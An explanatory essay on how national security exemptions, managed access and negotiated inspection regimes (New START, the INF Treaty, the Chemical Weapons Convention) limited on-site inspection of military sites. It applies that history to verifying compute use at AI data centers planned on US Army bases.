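# National security exemptions and limits on inspection of military AI facilities

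## Why states keep foreign inspectors out of military sites

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build or hold. Many rely on on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a site to check compliance. Governments find these visits hardest to accept at military sites, and have protected many of those sites with national security exemptions, which let a state leave an activity or site out of a law or treaty, or refuse access to it, on security grounds. Most experience with this issue concerns nuclear and chemical weapons, but it now also arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models in AI data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of specialized chips.

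Privately run data centers may soon stand on US Army land. In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for a data center on about 1,384 acres of Fort Bliss, Texas, and the developer CyrusOne for another on about 1,201 acres of Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would finance, build and operate the centers, but neither deal was final then, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* gave the planned size as 2.5 to 3 gigawatts at Fort Bliss and 1 gigawatt at Dugway, with a percentage of each center's capacity going to the Army. By late November the Army was offering 25-year leases for power plants and data centers on nine more bases, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026).

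The United States and China have no agreement to limit the size of AI training runs. If they did, could Chinese or other outside inspectors still check what an American data center's chips were computing after it took on classified military work? Could American inspectors do so at a center run by the Chinese military? The best available evidence is how states have treated inspectors at other military sites.

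### Three ways a site stays closed

A military site can be *out of scope*, meaning that the agreement does not cover it. New START is a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the treaty sets no limit on missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space, so missile defense interceptors are not counted.

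The exemption for nuclear material is more troubling. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty accept "safeguards", a system of accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on their material in peaceful use. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement allows a state to move material into a military use other than explosives, once it has made an arrangement with the agency. Naval propulsion was one use that came up in the negotiations, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP 2023). Carlson (2021) noted that the ban on nuclear weapons still applies to the fuel in a submarine's reactor but safeguards may not, so on the face of it the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted that fuel to a bomb.

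With *limited access*, the agreement covers the site and inspectors can enter, but they do not see everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member may request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site on another member's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the site may be declared or undeclared. The inspected state then has a right to managed access, which means it can negotiate the terms of entry and hide unrelated secrets but must still help inspectors determine whether it is complying. The Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists protective measures that include shrouding computers and logging them off. These measures hinder inspectors little at a chemical plant, but at an AI data center they would hide what the inspectors came to check.

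*Refusal* means that the owner of a site covered by an agreement keeps inspectors out, either under a right that the agreement reserves or in breach of it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* records that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Other governments can infer nothing about cheating from the fact that a site is outside an agreement's scope, and only a new or amended agreement would open it to inspectors. When access is limited, the dispute is about whether the evidence inspectors can still see is good enough. Refusing access invites suspicion, which can be mistaken. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, according to *Why Arms Control Is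 So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019).

### Who inspects, and what they may do

Nuclear verification has two traditions, and writers on AI often fail to distinguish them, as Panda and James McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)*. In one, an international body checks that a civilian program really is civilian, as the IAEA does by looking for the diversion of nuclear material in quantities that would matter for a weapon. In the other, rival states check each other against negotiated terms. An AI data center leased to a company on an army base could plausibly fall under either.

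Under New START, an example of state-to-state inspection, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases within a yearly inspection quota. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, each missile, launcher and bomber had to carry a unique identifier, and inspectors could verify the actual number of warheads, whereas the earlier START treaty had credited each type of missile with a standard load. If the owner said that an object on the front of a missile was not nuclear, inspectors could use radiation detectors to test that claim alone, and neither side had to hand over the object's design.

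An international team carries out challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it may not include nationals of the requesting or inspected state. At the perimeter, the team may use monitoring instruments and take wipe, air, soil or effluent samples. It may also log and photograph vehicles leaving the site and, within limits, inspect them. The team and the inspected state negotiate which buildings inside the site the team enters and what it does there. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive procedure they think acceptable, and they may not seek or document information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation.

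International inspectors should worry a state less than inspectors from its rival, but both sides would have to trust them. Coe and Vaynman observe that, in principle, a third party could see everything and report only whether the state was complying, so neither side would have to choose between assurance and secrecy. In practice, one side may doubt that the monitor would report the other's violations, or fear that its rival will infiltrate the inspectorate with spies, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

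### The least access that assures and the most that is safe

Coe and Vaynman argue that states find it hard to choose between assurance and secrecy because inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base, or what else the state has and lacks. Arming is enormously expensive (they put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of world production), and rivals who agreed to do less of it could both be better off. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't agree. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could dispel that fear by allowing inspections if inspections were not themselves dangerous.

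In their model one state may arm in secret and the other may respond, by attacking or by arming in turn. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. Opening up raises the chance that the other side detects secret arming, and it may also improve the other side's prospects in a war. A deal then has to meet two requirements. Detection must be likely enough that cheating does not pay. And the access must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its side of the bargain. If the level of access is measured by the chance of catching a cheat, an agreement with inspections is possible only when

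**least access that assures ≤ most access that is safe.**

The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model itself. The inspected state gains 30 from secret arming if it goes undetected and loses 20 if the other side finds out. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating yields 30 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* on average, which drops to zero at *p* = 0.6, so access that gives a 60 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The monitoring state gains 40 from keeping the deal and 50 × *p* from breaking it and using the inspectors' knowledge in an attack, since better access yields better targets. It keeps the deal as long as *p* is no higher than 0.8. Both sides therefore have reason to keep the deal when the chance of detection is between 60 and 80 percent.

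If the same activity takes place on a military base, every extra door opened to inspectors also exposes air defenses and communications. Breaking the deal becomes worth 100 × *p*, and the most inspection the inspected state can safely offer falls to 40 percent. The other side still needs 60 percent, so there is no deal, even though the inspected state is no more tempted to cheat than before. A larger temptation can have the same effect. At the original site, if secret arming were worth 90 instead of 30, the necessary chance of detection would rise to about 82 percent, just above the safe maximum of 80.

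States do not need to admit inspectors if national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors), perhaps with help from spies, already reveal enough to verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 this way. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign governments could expect to learn of it. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspection, which Britain resisted. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", a weakness that was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it.

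Inspectors need more access when a state could arm quickly, when the new arms would greatly shift the balance of power, or when the banned activity looks like a permitted one. A state can safely allow less access when other secrets are "colocated" with whatever the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier in a country where the military runs the relevant sites than in one where civilian firms own them. If they are right, moving a data center onto a military base makes it harder to inspect even if its computing stays the same.

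The archives show that officials worried about exposure. It is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome, because a government that does not want an agreement also has reason to cite espionage. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership itself came to suspect that its generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that ways to prove compliance without aiding espionage do not matter until both sides are open to a deal in principle. Panda likewise judges the main obstacles to nuclear verification to have been political. Coe and Vaynman partly answer this by arguing that domestic hawks can block agreements because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. Vaynman has since given politics a larger, independent role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*,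 a summary of her 2026 book, a change of leadership or social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes an agreement possible. The inequality is best read as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an agreement with inspections.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose that the two limits depend on two features of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use or, for the purposes of an agreement, banned from permitted use. Inspectors need to see more when it is low. *Integration* is how deeply the technology is embedded in other military and economic activity. When it is high, inspectors learn about much more than what they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both features, and the combinations of high and low give four situations.

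| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Exposure is the main problem: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Detection is the main problem: nuclear material | "Dead zone": anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons |

Nuclear technology shows why a dual-use technology can still be open to inspection. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of a country's military and industry, so an inspector who sees an entire plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. Spacecraft are not separate in this way. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses used satellites. American and Soviet negotiators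 tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons.

A technology can also move from one cell of the table to another. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet military missiles and space rockets still shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed, and both probably helped.

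### What an AI data center holds

An AI data center contains mostly ordinary equipment, including servers, cooling, power supplies, and a fast network that lets thousands of chips work on one problem. Inspectors care about the workload, which is the computation the center is running, such as training a model or answering users. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Much the same hardware can train a commercial chatbot one month and a model for choosing military targets the next, and the building looks the same from above in both months.

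The model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, since a thief could run the model without paying to train it. An intelligence agency's questions to a model also reveal what the agency is looking for, and the data it supplies may reveal its collection methods. The backup power equipment is sensitive too, because an inspector who toured it would know what an attacker had to hit. Cook reported that the Army wants leased sites on the nine bases now on offer to be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it up for at least 14 days. 李 writes in *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power") that the Army's long-term plan is for campuses that deliberately combine commercial computing with on-site energy and the processing of sensitive military data.

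Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the dead zone in 2023. They expected signs of military use to be hidden in source code, and expected AI to spread so widely through armed forces and economies that states would be unwilling to show their algorithms to anyone. They suggested that governments try to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but conceded that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. AI is the case they are most pessimistic about, but their data do not test it, so the forecast deserves some caution. The 24 technologies they studied are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only enable or enhance weapons, which is how they describe AI.

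Their forecast also concerns military applications of AI, but an agreement could instead cap the computing used to train a model. Such a cap is easier to check than a ban on a particular use because data centers and their power sources are visible and an agreement could require the centers to produce logs of use, as Daley (2026) points out when applying Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI in *Proving the Negative*. This improves distinguishability but does not change integration. If a center also served an intelligence agency, its logs could show a foreign inspector when the agency had been busy.

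## How missile plants and bases were first opened to inspectors, 1955 to 1991

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected this as spying. The Soviet Union would have given up more in the exchange. Anyone could already learn a good deal about American bases and arms factories from newspapers and road maps, while the Soviet Union closed entire cities to foreigners and relied on secrecy to defend itself against a richer rival. Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. Around 1960 Khrushchev was boasting of long-range missiles that he had hardly begun to deploy, and inspectors traveling the country might have found that out. The British Admiralty had a similar fear about inspection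 in 1932.

### Three inspections a year or seven

The first long negotiations over inspections concerned a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air, but, as Daley notes, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Someone would have to visit the site of a doubtful tremor to be sure what had caused it.

In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, while the United States suggested 20, according to a chronology in Time. Fifteen months later the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and accused the West of wanting to send "NATO spies" into the country. Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy of December 19, 1962, but would allow two or three at most, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The United States reduced its demand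 to seven in February 1963, and neither side moved further.

Daley describes both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept; neither came from seismologists. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. If instruments recorded a hypothetical 50 doubtful tremors a year, seven visits would cover 14 percent of them and three would cover 6 percent. Either number could deter cheating only if the inspecting side chose its visits well, so the procedures mattered as much as the total. The two governments had not agreed on the procedures either.

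The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The Western powers had long favored a partial ban as an alternative to a complete one, and in July 1963 Khrushchev signaled that he would accept it, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The negotiators in Moscow then needed only 12 days to agree to end tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades.

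### Limits that satellites could check

The first agreements on long-range nuclear weapons also did not provide for inspectors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, which limited missile defenses and launchers such as silos and submarine tubes. Each government could count these by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the agreements' term for satellites and other remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a database of 33 arms control treaties and found ten such promises and seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two states.

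Satellites were less useful for monitoring mobile missiles. In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile that could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometers and was launched from a mobile transporter. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) reported that the Soviet Union had at least 396 SS-20 launchers at operational bases by January 1985. A satellite could photograph the bases, but it could not look inside a shed or show how many spare missiles a factory had made. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that as late as March 1987 the United States had never seen the missile itself. The Soviet Union also encoded more than 90 percent of the flight data that its missiles transmitted during tests.

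### Washington asks for any site, then retreats

The Soviet Union accepted limited inspection in the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement among 35 states about large military exercises. Teams of four officers could observe an exercise, and the host had no right to refuse them. States carried out only five such inspections in 1987, according to Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. Showing a rival a missile factory was much harder than letting it watch an exercise held in the open.

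The Reagan administration also sought access to missile factories. It was negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which was to limit ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and ultimately abolished them. In March 1987 it proposed that each side station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities. Inspectors could also visit any suspect facility at short notice, and the host could not refuse. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets could in principle demand to inspect CIA headquarters. He expected them not to, because the United States would then demand to inspect the KGB's, and the Soviets had more to lose. Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package.

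Moscow came much closer to accepting it than they had expected. In April a Soviet negotiator said that his side's draft allowed inspection at military bases, depots and factories, including those in third countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive verification that month than the United States was prepared to accept. Soviet missile plants presumably held much the same kind of secrets as in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, but the leadership had changed. This supports the view that politics matters more than the danger of exposure.

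Washington's next move supports the other side of that argument. In late August it withdrew its demand for continuous inspection of missile plants and proposed sharp limits on short-notice visits to suspect sites. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main reason was opposition from intelligence agencies and European allies (*U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*). The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy opposed short-notice visits to places where inspectors might observe intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to visits near their own sensitive bases.

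The United States had risked little by demanding inspections while everyone expected the Soviets to refuse. Time reported that some hard-liners had even seen the demand as a way to make the Soviets reject a treaty. "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be," said Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall."

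The administration defended the change on other grounds. The March proposal would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe, but in July Gorbachev had agreed to scrap these missiles worldwide. The White House argued that once no legal missiles remained, there would be no factories or operating bases for them to inspect. This was a fair point, since a single SS-20 anywhere would then prove a violation. But the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times ranked it second, behind the objections of agencies and allies. Reagan also badly wanted the treaty, so he didn't need a pretext to avoid one. The change is therefore stronger evidence that concern about exposing a country's own sites can limit inspection than complaints from a government that wants no agreement. American negotiators made a similar retreat in the chemical weapons talks.

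The treaty the two leaders signed in December 1987 left out the most demanding element of the "any time and place" proposal of March, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have honored it. The National Security Archive describes the treaty's inspections as based on that proposal, but Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, said in 1988 that the treaty was "not an anytime/anywhere regime."

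### Inspections at listed sites

The treaty instead named the places inspectors could visit. Harahan counts 130 on the Soviet side, in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and 31 on the American side, in the United States and five countries of Western Europe. The countries hosting the missiles also had to consent, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out. The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection.

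| Inspection | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The declared numbers of missiles and launchers, in the 60 days from July 1, 1988 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and launchers |
| Closeout | That treaty-related activity at a site had ended |
| Short-notice | That banned activity had not resumed, during the three years of reductions and for ten years afterward |
| Gate monitoring | That no banned missile left one chosen plant in each country |

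In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections and Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items that the treaty covered.

Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, a team could enter any building, container or vehicle at a declared site if it was large enough to hold a banned missile, a missile stage, a launcher or associated support equipment. Inspectors could not search a space further if it was too small or if the host showed that no such item could get into it. When they found a large covered object during a short-notice visit, the host had to show that it was not a banned missile. The host could do this by lifting part of the cover, or by weighing or measuring the object, without revealing what it was.

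The protocol also limited each team to ten inspectors and 24 hours at a site, or up to 32 hours if the escorts agreed. Escorts took all photographs, at the inspectors' request and with the team's instant cameras, and each side kept a copy. The host examined all equipment at the point of entry to make sure it could be used only for the inspection. Inspection rights covered only the declared site, so inspectors had no right to enter a nearby building even if they suspected it.

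### How the gate at Votkinsk worked

The missile plant in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, was especially hard to monitor. It had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant and check every departing vehicle around the clock, but they could not enter the plant.

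The protocol gave all large shipments a single exit and allowed at most two other exits, which sensors watched. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter, and aircraft could not land inside it except in an emergency. At the main gate the check went as follows:

1. The Soviet side declared every shipment large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage, and stated whether there was a missile of that size inside.
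2. The Americans could weigh and measure any departing vehicle. If it was too small or too light, they let it go.
3. If a vehicle was large enough but supposedly carried no such missile, the inspectors looked inside for containers that could hold one. The Soviet side had to show that any they found did not.
4. If the vehicle did carry a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister from outside and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and measure the stages, while the missile stayed inside.

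The eight viewings guarded against the shipment of an SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister. The plant could not know which canisters the Americans would choose, so any hidden SS-20 might be discovered. The rest of the plant's work remained secret.

The imaging equipment, an X-ray system called CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. The Americans had arrived in July 1988, but the system was still not operating in early 1990, when Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety and the storage of its data. In March they took three missile railcars away without letting the Americans scan them, according to a chapter of Harahan's history on the FAS website. The inspectors measured by hand instead and had one of the canisters opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and scanning began by the end of the month. During the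 20 months without CargoScan, the inspectors had still been able to use the other checks.

Soviet inspectors had a matching post at Magna, Utah, where a private company, Hercules, had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. The plant was chosen mainly for reciprocity, since the United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Hercules still produced other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered or left the fenced area each week. Soviet inspectors could stop and measure any cargo larger than the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. The plant was opened to them even though it was privately owned. In March 1987, one senator had argued that Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter such plants.

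By the middle of 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Inspectors could confirm that these missiles were gone but could not rule out a secret stock at an unlisted site, so the United States still depended on its satellites and other intelligence for that. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times in January 1988, had made the related objection that national technical means would have to supply the reasons for any short-notice inspection.

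Gate monitoring also relied on missiles being too big to leave a factory except by rail or on a large truck. By contrast, model weights can leave a data center through a cable. Guards at the data center's gate could count the chips going in and out but would not learn what those chips had computed.

### What START I added for suspect sites

Negotiators for START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had closely followed the work at Votkinsk and Magna. They kept permanent monitoring at missile plants, as the title of the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* indicates. They also created "suspect-site inspections", which let each side confirm that the other was not secretly assembling mobile long-range missiles or their first stages.

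These inspections covered only plants that the two governments had agreed on in advance, a narrower right than the name suggests. Suspicion about another building did not give inspectors the right to enter it. Size criteria again determined what they could examine. The treaty's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, published by FAS, let them confirm the number and type of items declared at a site and check that no others were there. A government with doubts about an unlisted site could request a special visit, but the other side could refuse. Intelligence headquarters, weapons laboratories and bases with no declared missiles therefore stayed closed to inspectors. New START later limited inspections to declared sites as well.

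## How the right to inspect any site was negotiated for chemical weapons, 1984 to 1993

The INF Treaty and START I kept inspectors to places that both governments had listed. A ban on chemical weapons could not rely on lists, because shells filled with nerve gas look much like other shells and could be stored in almost any ammunition depot. Vice-President George Bush made this point in April 1984 to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of about 40 states in Geneva, when he presented an American draft treaty with "an entirely new concept" for verification. Two months earlier, the United Kingdom had argued in *Verification and Compliance* (1984) that regular visits to declared facilities would not necessarily reveal a violation, so members also needed a way to challenge each other.

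Under the American draft, members would have issued an "open invitation" to inspect their military sites at short notice. A British minister told Parliament in July 1986 that the Soviet Union refused to negotiate on these ideas (Hansard, 1986). Moscow regarded the draft as a ploy to prevent an agreement. The suspicion had some basis, since some hard-liners in Washington supported a similar demand in the INF talks to prevent an agreement there.

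Britain proposed a compromise the same month. A challenged state would still have to admit an international team, along with a representative of the state that had requested the inspection, and show that it was complying. But in exceptional circumstances, if the visit threatened legitimate secrets, it could offer other proof of compliance instead. The treaty's rules have been traced to both the American and the British proposals. In GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), American government auditors traced the draft convention to the 1984 American text. A British minister said that the challenge procedure under discussion came largely from the 1986 British paper, according to Hansard's *Disarmament policy*. Both claims are plausible, since the American draft supplied the demand for short-notice entry to military sites and the British paper added the inspected state's right to prove compliance by other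 means.

### British inspectors at British bases

Britain's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office then carried out six practice challenge inspections at British government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). Ministers believed that no other country had yet done this at military facilities (Hansard, 1989).

The first two exercises took place at depots for conventional ammunition, and Britain described them in a paper to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). In October 1988 four inspectors spent two days at a depot of about 20 square kilometers with more than 200 storage buildings. They could go anywhere and pick cases of ammunition at random for staff to open. In March 1989 five inspectors visited a smaller depot of about 4 square kilometers. They put seals on all the gates before accepting a tour, then took soil samples and compared the drains and pipes with the site's chart. The hosts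 had covered displays of sensitive information and handed out only a schematic plan. Neither depot held anything secret enough to justify closing a building, so for the second exercise the organizers invented "sensitive" areas that inspectors could enter only under strict limits or not at all.

The inspectors at the second depot thought they had learned what they needed, although the hosts answered only relevant questions. A partial view satisfied them on several occasions. But the visits also revealed the types of ammunition, the rough size of the stocks, the bases' procedures, and the layout and capacity of the stores. At a large depot, the hosts could move sensitive stock around afterward to make this knowledge less useful.

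The trials exposed two practical problems. Trucks could remove considerable quantities of ammunition in as little as 48 hours, so Britain suggested sending an advance party to seal a site as soon as another state issued a challenge. It was also surprisingly hard to prove that a particular shell was not a chemical weapon. Handbooks of markings were inconclusive, and some were classified. An X-ray could reveal liquid inside the shell, but might also reveal secret details of its design. Another option was to fire the shell or cut it open with a small explosive charge, but only at a suitable range or demolition area. Britain had not settled on a method when its minister William Waldegrave presented the paper in June 1989. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1989) reports him saying that negotiators were still uncertain how to combine rigorous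 verification with the protection of legitimate secrets.

### Letting inspectors choose one bunker in five

Later trials took inspectors to much more secret sites, including a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons and a facility that designed and made components for them. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, described both visits in *Inspections on Request* (1990). He explained that hosts in the early trials had made inspectors argue for every small increase in access. When the inspectors finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more access.

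At the air force station, the hosts instead let the inspectors choose 20 percent of the visible storage bunkers to enter. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff masked certain features, and someone checked that the staff carried nothing away. At the component site, the hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about 40 zones, which did not always match its rooms, and offered access to up to 20 percent of them. Inside the chosen zones, they covered only equipment they considered too small to contain anything relevant. They subdivided the most sensitive zones and let the inspectors choose among the parts.

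This technique, called *random selective access*, protected the site's secrets well. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, yet the team could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled. Cooper also thought that letting inspectors choose zones freely practically ruled out chemical weapons at the site, because the hosts could not have predicted where the inspectors would go. The same reasoning applied at Votkinsk, where American inspectors could have opened eight canisters a year.

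Cooper was too confident about what random selection could detect. If a host had hidden something in one of 40 zones, inspectors who chose eight would have had only a 20 percent chance of finding it. The chance would have been 61 percent if four zones held banned items and 92 percent if ten did. Random selection is therefore likely to find a large stockpile but unlikely to find a few shells in one room, though a one-in-five risk of exposure may still deter a government with much to lose. A host could double the chance of finding a single hidden item by offering 16 zones instead of eight, but inspectors would also see twice as much of the building. The share of zones a host opens is a practical measure of the trade-off between assurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

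The trials were also less adversarial than a real challenge inspection would be. British teams acted as both inspectors and hosts, and neither the 1989 paper nor Cooper's article describes hosts hiding a mock chemical weapon for the inspectors to find. The trials are better evidence that a military site can protect its secrets during an inspection than that inspectors would catch a determined cheat.

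In March 1989, France held an inspection exercise at a civilian chemical plant that had secretly diverted a small amount of an intermediate chemical for the test. The inspectors detected the diversion, even though the plant had concealed prices and the names of suppliers and customers in the accounts they used, and collected their numbered notebooks each evening. The exercise, which France reported to the Conference on Disarmament, shows that inspectors can find cheating in partly censored records. But it simulated a routine inspection, and the team had visited the plant beforehand.

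Other countries soon ran practice challenge inspections too. France held one in June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that it called "not particularly sensitive", according to the bulletin that published Cooper's article. A list of documents in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* shows that East Germany submitted its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) that July, and that Britain and West Germany had carried out two joint inspections by February 1991.

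### Washington gives up "anytime, anywhere"

In late 1990 negotiators still expected that states would be able to request inspections "anytime, anywhere" and that nobody could refuse them. Cooper's examples of possible sites included a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex. He wrote that a government might classify a site's existence but could not plausibly deny it once another member had asked to inspect the site. The talks had nevertheless become less confrontational, and in August 1990 the delegations had agreed to call the procedure "inspection on request", a term that the final treaty does not use.

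In July 1991 the United States proposed a more limited procedure, which Australia, Britain and Japan co-sponsored (Hansard, 1991). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, complained in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that Washington had abandoned its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections, and said this concession had helped speed up the talks. By then the American position would have let a government refuse a challenge inspection of an undeclared site if the visit conflicted with its legal obligations, according to *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, 1992).

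Stockton's study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency was about the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Challenge inspections were particularly hard to reconcile with that protection because they were based on suspicion and required no warrant. The study found this problem only at private sites, since the Constitution does not protect the federal government itself from searches. It also found that the government could probably make contractors waive their rights as a condition of a contract, and recommended doing so for contractors whose work involved national security. By this reasoning, a company that ran a data center for the military would have a weaker constitutional claim against inspectors than a company with no government contract.

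Constitutional rights therefore cannot explain why the US government wanted to limit access to its own bases. More likely, American agencies feared what inspectors would see, as they had in the INF talks.

The final treaty was stricter than the American position. Its rules on access mention constitutional obligations only as something a state may take into account when deciding how much to show inspectors. A state cannot cite them to refuse an inspection, although Congress later wrote a right of refusal into American law. The negotiators finished on September 3, 1992, and the United States and 129 other countries signed the treaty in January 1993, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

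### From the request to the gate

The treaty limits what inspectors may see at military sites, but it does not exempt those sites. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) covers "any facility or location" on another member's territory or under its control, and that member "shall permit" the inspection. It makes no exception for bases, intelligence agencies or nuclear weapons plants. The rule also applies to the great powers. Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, contrast this equality with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few countries legitimately possess weapons that all others must renounce.

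Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex contains the detailed procedure. It binds members as fully as the articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

A member begins a challenge by sending a request to the Director-General and the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international agency in The Hague. The Director-General, who runs the inspectorate, must acknowledge the request within an hour. The Executive Council is a committee of member states. The request has to explain the suspected violation and supply "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. It also states the size and type of the site, but the requesting member can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive.

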